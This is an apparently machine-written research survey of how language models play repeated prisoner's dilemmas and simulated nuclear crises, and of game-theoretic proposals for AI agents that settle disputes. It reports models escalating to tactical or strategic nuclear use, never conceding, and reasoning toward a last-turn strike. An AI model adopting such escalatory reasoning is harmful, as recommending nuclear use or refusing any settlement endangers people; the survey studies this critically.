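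This looks like a grudge, but it earned GPT-4 90 points, with nothing in the first round and 10 in each of the other nine. Forgiving the program at once would have earned it 72. Points can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 cooperated throughout with a program that never defected, although it could have earned more by betraying it. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that other players sometimes make mistakes, it began to cooperate again after the defection, so its refusal to forgive depended partly on how it interpreted the betrayal.

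Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, avoided the problem of a known last round by ending each match at random. Mutual cooperation earned 3 points, mutual defection 1, and a successful betrayal 5 for the traitor and 0 for the victim. Let δ be the chance of another round. If a betrayal would end cooperation for good, staying honest pays when

3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

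which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. Cooperation is therefore sustainable when the chance of ending after each round is 10% or 25%, but not when it is 75%.

The two researchers ran seven tournaments in which models played one another and classic strategies, and successful players increased in number between phases. In one tournament, three small models played one another and two programs, one that estimated its opponent's strategy and one that moved at random. The table shows how often each model cooperated in the round after a breakdown.

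| Model | After the other side betrayed it | After both sides defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 62.6% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.3% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.1% | 15.1% |

Returning to cooperation after mutual defection more closely resembles ending a conflict, and both Claude and GPT-4o mini did it less often. If each copy chose independently, two copies of Claude would both return to cooperation in the next round about 16% of the time, and two copies of Gemini about 2%.

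These percentages varied with the tournament's setup. In an earlier tournament with the same 10% chance of ending but more of the classic strategies, GPT-4o mini forgave a betrayal only 15.5% of the time. When the chance of ending rose to 75%, Gemini cooperated in 2.2% of its moves and GPT-4o mini in 95.7%. Gemini took over two thirds of the population and GPT-4o mini died out. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that Google's models are ruthless, OpenAI's trusting and Anthropic's the most forgiving. But they ran each tournament only once, and the three-way comparison used one small model per company.

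Some of those findings don't hold for newer models. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while Google's rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, so one model's behavior is a poor guide to how the same company's next model, or even its other current models, will play.

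Comparing results between the two studies is risky. In one of the random-ending tournaments, GPT-4o mini cooperated 87.6% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 85.2%, but in Affonso's games the rates were 50.3% and 28.5%. The models in his games knew how many rounds there would be and faced different opponents, and either difference could explain the drop. The changes between model generations are more trustworthy because he tested all the models in the same way.

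Anthropic's larger models were still the most cooperative, at around 70%, but a cooperative model isn't necessarily a forgiving one. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated, yet Affonso classes it as a "strict reciprocator", a type that rarely cooperates after a defection. A model can have a high overall cooperation rate because it never starts a conflict, and may still be poor at ending one.

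The models also behaved differently in the last round, when nobody can retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, so a truce with it would last only as long as it expected another round. This fits the older result that Gemini adjusts to the game's likely length.

How much history a model can see may also matter. *The Memory Curse* (2026) links longer recall to weaker intentions to cooperate, although some models stayed cooperative. Llama 4 Scout weighed the gain from undercutting its partner against the punishment that might follow when it could see only two past rounds, but when it could see 80, it described a settled pattern of cooperation and reasoned from that.

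When models from different companies bargained over how to divide a sum, Affonso found that they demanded between 32% and 51% of it, and that how often a model cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma did not predict how much it demanded. Someone choosing a model to negotiate a contract and then keep the relationship going would need to test bargaining and cooperation separately.

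## Simulated nuclear crises in which no model conceded

Researchers have tested how language models behave when continuing a conflict could lead to nuclear war. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Schneider and colleagues (2024) put five models in charge of imaginary nations. All five escalated in some form, and in rare cases models used nuclear weapons. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

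Kenneth Payne, who ran the repeated-game tournaments with Alloui-Cros, later gave more capable models a menu of actions that included eight ways to back down. The models chose none of the eight in 21 simulated crises. They may have been unwilling to concede, but Payne's rules also gave them little reason to.

### How the game worked

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. State Alpha has better technology and more warheads. State Beta has a much larger army and a leader who takes risks. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, and the games lasted 329 turns in total.

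On each turn, both models went through the same three steps without seeing the other's choice:

1. They assessed the situation, including whether the opponent's threats were credible.
2. They predicted the opponent's next action.
3. They announced an intended action, called a signal, and chose a real one, which could be different.

The models chose their actions from a ladder of 30 options, which Payne adapted from the work of the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. They saw the options described in words, without the numbers that determined their effects. The table shows nine of the options.

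| Value | Option | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| −95 | Complete Surrender | Withdraw unconditionally and pay reparations |
| −15 | Diplomatic De-escalation | Stop military activity and propose a ceasefire |
| −5 | Minimal Concession | Make symbolic gestures of restraint |
| 0 | Return to Start Line | Send all forces back to their pre-crisis positions |
| 80 | Major Conventional Operations | Launch a full-scale assault |
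| 125 | Nuclear Signaling | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 450 | Limited Nuclear Use | Strike a military target with a tactical weapon |
| 850 | Strategic Nuclear Threat | Target major cities and demand surrender |
| 1000 | Strategic Nuclear War | Attack the capital and population centers |

### Less force, but no concessions

No model chose a concession, meaning an option below zero. The mildest action any of them took was Return to Start Line, which made up 6.9% of choices (45 of about 650). If the models had conceded 1% of the time and each choice had been independent, the probability of seeing no concessions in 650 choices would have been about 0.1%. The sample is large enough to show that concessions were at least very rare in these scenarios.

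The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, which is different from giving up something they held or claimed. The option Return to Start Line can do both, because a side that has advanced gives up ground when it sends its forces home. Payne classes this option as the status quo and ranks a ceasefire proposal below it, although proposing a ceasefire may give up less.

GPT-5.2 mostly held back in its four games against other models without a deadline, and it lost all of them. Its opponents learned that it would announce restraint and keep to it, so they could escalate safely. Payne (2026) writes in *Shall we play a game?*, a short account of the study, that losing models "escalated or died trying", but that description is too strong for GPT-5.2. Claude was harder to predict than GPT-5.2. Its actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels, but when it chose an action in the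 middle of the ladder, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games and strategic threats in 76%. The first figure counts every action worth 450 or more as tactical use, but the options worth 850 and 950 are threats, so a model that threatened cities without firing anything would count too. Both figures are also shares of games, and the share of decisions was much smaller. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that even the most aggressive model chose options at this level in at most 11% of its actions.

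### Deliberate strikes and accidents

Payne built accidents into the game. Whenever a model chose an action worth 125 or more, there was a 5%, 10% or 15% chance that the program would replace it with an action one to three rungs higher. Only the affected side learned that the escalation was unintended. Accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games.

Strategic Nuclear War, the highest option, occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, by the fourth turn of a game against GPT-5.2. The other two cases were accidents after GPT-5.2 chose less extreme options, with values of 950 and 725.

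The forum post objects that accidents could only make an action more aggressive, which biased the recorded results toward escalation. It also criticizes Payne for describing GPT-5.2 as willing to reach the top of the ladder. That criticism is fair, although Payne states elsewhere in the paper that GPT-5.2 never chose the top option.

Payne prompted the models to consider telling their opponents about accidents, but none did, and the opponents took the accidental escalation for deliberate aggression. In the repeated games, GPT-4 resumed cooperation after a betrayal once it was told that other players sometimes make mistakes. Admitting the accidents might have had a similar effect in the simulated crises.

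### What the rules rewarded

On each turn, the side on the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap, with adjustments for nuclear weapons. A lead of 5.0 won the game outright, which Payne calls a knockout. If time ran out first, the side with more territory won. A game could also end if one side surrendered or if both chose Strategic Nuclear War on the same turn, but it couldn't end by agreement.

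This made proposing a ceasefire a poor move. Suppose State Beta launches a major assault, worth 80. If Alpha does the same, the gap is zero and neither side gains. If Alpha proposes a ceasefire, worth −15, the gap is 95 and Beta gains territory. Beta also has no way to accept the proposal, and the game would continue even if both sides proposed a ceasefire on the same turn.

Escalating had drawbacks, since heavy fighting wore down both sides' forces and nuclear-level actions risked accidents. But a side could lose most of its army and still win with a lead of 5.0, because destruction didn't affect the final result. In Fearon's model, the losses from fighting create the bargaining range. Payne's score left out those losses and was zero-sum, so two players who agreed about the odds would have had no settlement that both preferred to fighting, even if the rules had allowed one.

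The rules also rewarded players for crossing the nuclear threshold. Until one side took an action that counted as tactical nuclear use, a threat to destroy cities gained only as much territory as an action worth 350. After that, the threat counted at its full value of 850 or 950.

Every game had a winner, and only two or three went to whichever side was ahead when time ran out. The exact number is unclear because Payne's figures conflict. Payne reports in the text that 86% of games, or 18, ended in knockouts, but a table lists 19: 8 of the 9 open-ended games and 11 of the 12 with a deadline. Payne also writes that eight of the nine open-ended games ended before the 40-turn limit and two reached it, which adds up to ten. One of the eight may have been a knockout on turn 40.

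In one of these, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, and neither side went above Nuclear Signaling. The final balance was −0.48, less than a tenth of a knockout lead, but the rules still made one side the winner. Payne describes the game as a stalemate, and it is the closest any game came to a lasting truce.

The instructions added to the pressure. In every scenario, Payne warned the players about the consequences of holding back or losing:

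| Scenario | Time limit | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance test | None | Backing down will drive allies to the rival |
| Power transition (two versions) | None | The declining power will face challenges worldwide if it backs down |
| Resource race | 15 turns | The side with more territory takes everything |
| First strike | 15 turns | Failing to strike first means certain destruction |
| Regime survival | 20 turns | Defeat will destroy the political system |
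| Standoff | 12 turns | Failing to resolve the crisis will be a major defeat |

Payne ruled out a partial victory in the resource race, so an even outcome was worth nothing. Gemini made its deliberate strategic strike in the first-strike scenario, under instructions that success required "decisive nuclear action".

### How much the rules explain

The models weren't simply playing to gain as much territory as possible, or GPT-5.2 would have escalated much more in its open-ended games. If they had been playing only to win, these rules and warnings would be enough to explain why none of them conceded.

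The territory rule also can't explain why the models chose Return to Start Line 45 times and Minimal Concession never. Against an assault worth 80, the two options leave gaps of 80 and 85, a tiny difference on a scale that goes up to 1000, and the models couldn't see these numbers anyway. The wording is a more likely explanation, because a model that has just read that backing down will be disastrous has an obvious reason to avoid an option with "concession" in its name.

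Payne offers two other explanations. Training may have taught the models how to escalate but not how to capitulate, or the models may believe that any concession would ruin their reputation, whatever their situation. Many of the reasons the models gave fit the second explanation. In one game, for example, Claude wrote that if it backed down, every rival would see that pressure worked. But its instructions had included a similar claim, so the statement is weak evidence of what Claude would have believed without them.

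Payne also answers the criticism that the Cold War setting determined the results. Each model played both states, and the three behaved very differently under the same descriptions. This is good evidence that the models had different tendencies, but it doesn't help to explain why none of them conceded, because all three played under the same rules.

### Why deadlines made GPT-5.2 more aggressive

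GPT-5.2 escalated much further and won more often in games with a deadline. Its median peak on the ladder rose from 175 to 900, and it won six of eight games against other models, compared with none of four without a deadline. The median of 900 includes the two accidental strategic strikes. Replacing these with the options GPT-5.2 actually chose lowers it to about 790.

The change in wins is less certain. If deadlines made no difference and the games were independent, a split this uneven in either direction would occur about 6% of the time.

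Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without. The games without deadlines were about alliances and the balance of power, while several of those with deadlines threatened the player's survival or offered the winner everything. Payne also mentions first-strike games without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 still held back. Those games would be better evidence for the effect of the deadline itself, but the paper's list of open-ended tournament games doesn't include the first-strike scenario.

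A deadline can change an agent's behavior without changing its values. Suppose a losing player has a 40% chance of winning if it uses nuclear weapons, but dislikes using them as much as giving up a 20% chance of winning. If it holds back, it has a 30% chance of recovering to win when many turns remain, but no chance on the last turn. It would therefore hold back early in the game and use the weapons on the last turn.

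| Time left | Value of holding back | Value of a nuclear strike | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many turns | 0.30 | 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 | Hold back |
| Last turn | 0 | 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 | Strike |

GPT-5.2 reasoned this way on the last turn of a resource race it was losing. It wrote that "there is no future turn to recover", then used a tactical nuclear weapon and won. Payne suggests that training on human ratings of its answers gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation rather than an absolute prohibition, although Payne couldn't examine that training. The fixed dislike of nuclear use in the example works like such a threshold.

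Deadlines have the opposite effect on negotiating programs like those in ANAC, which tend to accept worse offers as time runs out. In Payne's game, the losing side had no offer to accept, and running out of time meant defeat. A deadline in a real crisis could therefore encourage either compromise or desperate gambles, depending on what the losing side can still get by agreement.

The side that is ahead also has to anticipate a last-minute gamble by its opponent. In one standoff game, Claude was 3.98 ahead on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakness. GPT-5.2 then made a strategic nuclear threat and won by knockout. A side in Claude's position might have gained a lot from a settlement that locked in part of its lead.

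### Training texts or the game itself

In April, Ankit Panda, who studies nuclear policy, and the wargaming expert Andrew Reddie replied to the study in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026). They argue that games between language models provide evidence about the models, not about how people would fight a nuclear war. Payne also presents the work partly as a study of "machine psychology", but hopes that models, once calibrated against human behavior, can help explore real crises. Panda and Reddie are much more skeptical of that use.

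Panda and Reddie also suggest that models escalate partly because of the writing they learn from. The classic texts on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats, commitment and resolve, and governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Private discussions of the limits of those threats rarely reach the public, so models don't learn from them. Very little writing explains how a country should tolerate defeat when the alternative is general nuclear war, and Panda and Reddie encourage strategists to produce more.

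This is plausible, but Panda and Reddie didn't test it. Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, came closer to a test with a wargame of their own. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe three versions of a border crisis between two nuclear powers:

1. The AI players set their own goals. They avoided war, although there were some nuclear demonstrations.
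2. One side, Red, received additional tactical nuclear weapons. The players again found ways out, this time without demonstrations.
3. Red also received an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms. This time the players used nuclear weapons.

Giving one player something to win seems to have mattered more than giving it new weapons. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they emphasize that they can't identify the cause. Their game had different goals from Payne's, and it also let players describe any move they liked instead of choosing from a menu.

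One proposed experiment would run a fixed version of one model through the same scenario a few hundred times. Players would be given a goal in half the runs and choose their own in the other half. Within each half, some players would pick actions from a menu and others would act freely. If escalation followed the assigned goals, earlier studies would mainly have measured the effects of the game's setup.

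Another problem with free moves is that someone has to decide what they accomplish. Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, warns that when a language model is the referee, escalation can come from its rulings as well as from the players. Payne avoided this by using fixed rules. The proposed experiment would need the same referee in every condition, and preferably a check on the referee's decisions.

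Neither Payne's study nor this proposal includes the most direct control condition, a settlement that ends the game and has a known value. Suppose each side's score is its share of the disputed territory, minus 0.2 if there is a nuclear conflict. If the leading side has a 70% chance of winning all the territory, its expected score from fighting is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, and the other side's is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. A binding settlement that gives them 0.6 and 0.4 is better for both.

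Researchers could offer this settlement with the odds and costs stated, then repeat the test without the warnings about backing down. If models accepted it, the rules would probably explain most of the refusals in Payne's game. Refusals even without the warnings would be much stronger evidence that models are generally unwilling to settle. Also renaming "Minimal Concession" could show how much the label matters.

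### A benchmark without a contest to win

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) comes from Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington. It contains 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied which real country the model was advising and added sentences to some prompts. Eight models answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

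In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. The combined share of the two nuclear options ranged from 8% of responses for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation most often, in 58% of its responses, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use.

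So these models were willing to hold back when the question included that option and no opponent took territory as a result. But "no escalation" isn't a concession, since a country can choose it without giving anything up. The benchmark tests restraint, and a model that does well on it might still refuse every compromise.

Jensen and colleagues also checked whether their menu left out answers the models would have preferred. When they added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, the models chose it in 12 of 64 responses about escalation and 14 of 24 about arms control. Those 14 all proposed some form of conditional cooperation. Many real settlements are conditional in the same way, with each side acting only if the other does. A fixed menu of one-sided moves like Payne's leaves little room for such agreements.

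Jensen and colleagues found a modest effect from adding two sentences, one about a threat to the country's survival and one raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. Together, the sentences increased the share of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, with no significant change for the other five models. The country being advised made more difference, with the share averaging 31% across all models for North Korea and 10% for the United States.

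In repeated runs, all five answers to an escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of prompts a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Payne's tournament included only one to five games for each pair of models under each kind of time limit. The finding that no model conceded in any of 650 choices is reasonably secure, but the winners could easily change if Payne ran the same games again.

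### Reasoning in Japanese

In another experiment from August 2026, Touchent (*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*) asked nine models to advise State Alpha in the last round of a game that made holding back as unattractive as possible. Alpha had nuclear weapons and its opponent, Beta, had none. A launch would win immediately, with no possible retaliation. The prompt stated that Alpha's leaders expected to win and did not mention civilians or ethics.

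Touchent varied how well Alpha was doing. In one scenario Alpha was far behind and would lose unless it launched, in another the sides were level, and in the last Alpha was certain to win even without launching. Each model answered 30 times for each scenario in each language. The table gives the share of answers recommending a launch, first in English and then in Japanese, for four of the models.

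| Model | Alpha losing | Sides level | Alpha winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% → 43% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% → 90% | 93% → 17% | 40% → 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 53% → 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 97% |

In the losing scenario, more than half of Opus's Japanese answers accepted certain defeat rather than launch. Defeat was mentioned explicitly in 80% of its Japanese answers, compared with 3% of its English ones. Accepting defeat still didn't require Alpha to offer Beta anything, and in one of these answers Opus recommended the strongest conventional attack instead.

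Touchent tested whether the prompt language or the reasoning language was responsible by giving Sonnet the scenario in which Alpha was winning and telling it which language to reason in. With an English prompt, Sonnet launched 93% of the time when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt, the rates were 80% and 7%. The reasoning language therefore had a larger effect than the prompt language. A poor translation of the prompt can't explain the drop from 93% to 37%, because the prompt was in English both times.

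Touchent suggests that Japanese texts associate nuclear weapons more closely with their victims. This fits Panda and Reddie's idea that training texts influence escalation, but Touchent couldn't inspect the training data. The effect also isn't general, since GPT-5.2 and four other models launched in most cases in either language. A one-sentence instruction to reason in English raised Sonnet's launch rate from 40% to 93%, so its preference about launching is hard to describe as a settled disposition.

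GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, and its results show how much the design of a test matters:

| Study | Situation | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommends one of five options | Under 2% of responses |
| Payne | Crisis without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | Crisis with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Final round, no retaliation, prompt in English | 100% of responses |

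The percentages aren't directly comparable, because a game includes many decisions and Payne's figures may include strategic threats. Still, the same model went from almost never recommending nuclear use to always recommending it. A single escalation rate for GPT-5.2 would mean very little without a description of what it could win or lose and how much time it had.

### Comparison with people

Payne's study had no human players, so it can't show whether people would have conceded under the same rules. Jensen and colleagues describe a 2024 US–China wargame, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts, but those models are now very old.

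A newer paper, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, March 2026), compared six models with groups of students in four training simulations, about the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. Each group represented a country or organization, and in each round it chose one economic, one security and one political action from short menus. Instructors had rated the severity of every option. The wildfire simulation had one round and the others had two.

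The models chose the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time in the first round, and between 16% and 33% in the second. Every model chose significantly more severe actions in the second round, and the students' choices also became more severe. The models' explanations still sounded cooperative, and the most common main reason, given in roughly a third of them, was stability and de-escalation. A model's stated aim of calming a crisis therefore does not reliably predict whether its next action will do so.

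Differences in procedure may explain some of the second-round gap between students and models. Students discussed the results of the first round before choosing again. The published prompt asked a model to decide for every country in both rounds in one answer, so it couldn't respond to what the others had done. Harsher options in the second round would also make the choices more severe, even if attitudes stayed the same. To compare how readily people and models settle, researchers would have to give both the same news between rounds and include an agreement both sides could accept.

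## Proposals for agents that settle without being exploited

The models that disarmed in Welfare Diplomacy did well together until one player began taking their territory. Any agent that prefers settling to fighting faces this danger. The hawk-dove game, a standard model from evolutionary biology, shows how large the danger is.

Two players want a prize worth 10. A hawk fights for it, while a dove shares it with another dove and gives way to a hawk. The loser of a fight ends up with −20, so two evenly matched hawks average 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5 each.

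| Strategy | Result against a hawk | Result against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −5 | 10 |
| Dove | 0 | 5 |

If a share h of the population are hawks, a hawk averages −5h + 10(1 − h) = 10 − 15h and a dove averages 5(1 − h) = 5 − 5h. These are equal at h = 1/2, where everyone averages 2.5. Below that share, hawks do better and multiply, and above it, doves do. A population of only doves would average 5, but it isn't stable, because a single hawk would get 10 from every encounter.

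The same arithmetic applies to one agent that fights with probability h. An opponent that knows h can expect 10 − 15h from demanding the whole prize and 5 − 5h from offering to share, so it should demand everything whenever h is below one half. Against an agent that always yields, demanding brings 10 and sharing only 5. To deter such demands, the agent only has to fight more than half the time. But two agents that each fight 60% of the time will fight each other in 36% of their meetings and average only 1.4 each.

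### Why costly fights happen when a deal exists

Besides private information and unenforceable promises, Fearon considered indivisible prizes as a third reason why rational parties might fight.

Private information can cause a fight. In his example of a $100 prize and even odds, suppose that fighting would cost side A $20 and side B either $5 or $35. Only B knows its own cost, and A considers the two amounts equally likely. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to A and either $45 or $15 to B. If A offers $45, B always accepts and A keeps $55. If A offers $15, B accepts only when its cost is high, so A keeps $85 half the time and fights the other half, for an average of $57.50. A does better with the low offer, even though it leads to a fight half the time. B can't prevent the fight by announcing that its cost is low, because it would say the same if its cost were high.

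AI agents might be able to prove such facts, for instance by letting the other side inspect their code. A would then offer $45 to a low-cost B or $15 to a high-cost B, and never fight. But B won't always want to prove its costs. If A put the chance of high costs below about 45%, it would offer $45 to be safe, and a high-cost B that revealed the truth would lose $30.

Enforcement matters most when the balance of power is changing. Suppose A has an even chance of winning today but will have only a 20% chance next year. Fighting today is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to A. If A settles, B can reopen the dispute next year, when fighting will be worth 0.2 × $100 − $20 = $0 to A, and take nearly everything. So A fights now, although any permanent split that gave it between $30 and $70 would be better for both sides than fighting. No model proposed a ceasefire in Payne's nuclear crises, but a ceasefire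 couldn't have bound anyone there. The four-way draw that o3 offered Claude in Diplomacy couldn't have bound anyone either.

Software may make promises easier to enforce. A program can make its cooperation conditional on verifying that the other program has made the same commitment. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies a less demanding kind of promise, such as a promise to disarm, where the other side can see afterward if it was broken.

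The same ability can also cause fights. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If it takes time to verify a commitment, both may lock in the demand before either learns what the other has done. Each AI could agree to drop its demand if the other has made an incompatible one, but this would invite the other to demand more, so each might prefer to make its demand unconditional.

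Fearon gives less weight to indivisible prizes. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* agrees, since most disputes involve several issues and the parties can draw lots for whatever they can't split. But a lottery requires the loser to respect the result, which again raises the problem of enforcement. The post argues that private information and especially weak commitments contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war as countries compete over advanced AI.

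### Agents with different standards of fairness

Two agents can both want a fair deal and still fail to reach one. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a game in which two players must choose the same option, Bach or Stravinsky, or both get nothing. Bach gives one player 4 and the other 1, while Stravinsky gives each player 2. Bach has the higher total, and Stravinsky is better for the player who gets less. A fair coin flip between the two gives averages of 3 and 1.5, which maximizes the product of the players' results, another well-known standard. Each of these three standards therefore favors a different solution. If the payoffs were instead 3 and 2 for one option and 2 and 3 for the other, a fair coin flip would satisfy all three.

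Companies that train negotiating agents separately may unknowingly give them different standards for judging outcomes. To test what happens then, Stastny and colleagues trained agents for a game in which a red and a blue player collect coins on a grid. The players can take some coins only by stepping on them together, which gives the highest combined payoff but benefits one player more. Each player can also take coins of its own color alone. Under a standard that penalizes inequality, the disadvantaged player can therefore take some coins alone without retaliation.

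Each agent cooperated according to its standard and punished an opponent that seemed to be cheating. Some agents had only one standard, and others could switch between the two. The researchers then paired agents from separate training runs. A score of 0 means cooperation failed completely, and 1 means the result was ideal by at least one standard.

| First player's standard | Second player: highest total | Second player: less inequality | Second player: either |
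|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Less inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Cooperation collapsed in only one of the two mixed pairings, which scored 0.12. In that pairing, each agent probably held the standard that favored itself, so one took extra coins in the name of equality and the other punished it for stealing. With the standards reversed, each agent would have asked for less than the other was willing to give. Different standards may therefore be dangerous mainly when each agent's standard serves its own interests, which is likely when companies choose the standards for their own agents.

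A flexible agent, which accepts either standard, first checks whether its opponent is cheating or following a different standard. If the standards differ, the agent picks again at random from those it accepts. It punishes only cheating. This raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 when only the second player was flexible, and to 0.91 when the first player or both were.

Flexibility has the same weakness as playing dove. In the Bach or Stravinsky game, a flexible first player that meets an opponent committed to equality gets 2 instead of 4. That is better than nothing, but the opponent gained by refusing to compromise. Stastny and colleagues prove a general limit. If each standard's solution is stable, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only its own policy, then a player following one standard against an opponent following the other gets at most the lower of its payoffs from the two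 solutions. In this game that is 2 for the first player and 1 for the second. A policy that does better against a wider range of opponents can't be stable, so some opponent can exploit it.

The flexible agent is better protected than a pure dove because it adopts only standards on its list. Stastny and colleagues give the example of a game in which the two players can get either 15 and 10 or 1 and 11. No impartial standard recommends the second result, so an agent whose list contains only impartial standards would never agree to it, however stubborn its opponent. The experiments were also simple in that people wrote the list of standards and the agents knew each other's rewards, which real negotiators usually try to hide.

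### Making conflict cheaper without changing who wins

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) leave the dispute as it is and reduce the damage if it goes badly, so the parties don't have to agree on what is fair. A "safe Pareto improvement" is a change to a game that leaves every party at least as well off as before, however the original game would have turned out.

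In their main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each leaves the decision to a delegate. A delegate can demand the desert or refrain, and can send an army or only a political leader. A country with an army can invade one without, so both delegates will normally send armies. If both also demand the desert, the countries fight a devastating war.

The countries can instead tell their delegates to send only leaders, and to treat a clash between two leaders as if it were as bad as war. The table lists the first country's result, then the second's.

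| What the delegates do | Result with armies | Score the delegates are told to use | Actual result without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The delegates have the same scores as before, so they should make the same choices. Whenever those choices would have led to war, they now lead to a harmless quarrel. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, for example, each delegate demands the desert a quarter of the time, so the old instructions lead to war in one case out of 16. The new instructions raise each country's average from 0.75 to 1. The countries don't need to know or agree on how often war would happen to see that neither can lose from the change.

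The delegates must score a clash at the artificial −3 because, at its true value, demanding would always beat refraining and every game would end with 1 each. A country that expected to get the desert unopposed, worth 2, would reject that arrangement, but under the safe version it still gets 2. Each country must also make its instructions conditional on the other's, because a country that secretly sent an army against an unarmed neighbor would get 5 and leave the neighbor with −5.

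*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) extends the idea by letting the parties make payments. The parties commit to act on the result of a symbolic version of the game, which the delegates then play.

One of their schemes brings in an outsider. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other. If neither swerves, they lose 9 each, and every other result is worth 6 to them combined. The drivers agree to play a symbolic round first, and they sell the outsider a contract that pays 24 if that round ends in a crash. If it does, they choose a real result worth 6 instead of crashing, pay the outsider 24 and finish with −9 each. This is exactly what they would have lost in a real crash, so their reasons for swerving haven't changed. If the outsider expects each driver to hold course one time in six, the chance of a symbolic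 crash is 1/36 and a fair price for the contract is 24/36, or about 0.67. The drivers share that price whatever happens, and their average combined payoff rises from 5.33 to 6, the most the game can provide.

The scheme works only if the outsider can't influence the play and the price doesn't change what the drivers believe about each other. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested several kinds of improvement, though not the outsider scheme, on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Symbolic games with payments between the players made safe improvements possible much more often than earlier methods and produced larger gains, but they tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to use, since payments can divide the gains in many ways.

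That disagreement is a serious objection because it recreates the original dispute. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that a party can accept whichever safe improvement the other side proposes, as long as no further safe improvement is possible, and still be no worse off than without one. It has no such guarantee if it gives way over the desert itself.

A party may also demand more once it knows that conflict has become cheap, much as insurance can make people careless. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two conditions that would prevent this:

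- An agent's demands must be the same as if the other side had not joined the agreement.
- Its demands must be the same as if it had known in advance that the other side would not join.

An agent that always demands 60% meets the first condition. If it would have demanded only 50% had it expected the other side to stay out, it fails the second. The researchers don't yet know which condition a cautious counterpart would insist on. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) builds agreements that meet the first. Each side submits a program that makes its usual demands, and if the demands are incompatible, the programs replace the conflict with an outcome that is better for both. In the Center's illustration, one AI demands half of a contested prize and the other demands 80% and threatens to set off a doomsday device. They keep these demands but agree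 that if neither gives way, they will fight without the device.

Such an agreement must be in place before the conflict begins, and a well-meant safety rule could prevent that. The Center gives the example of developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI would be unable to adopt such an agreement. An exception to the rule would also be risky, since an AI might misjudge when the exception applied.

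### Redirecting threats to something harmless

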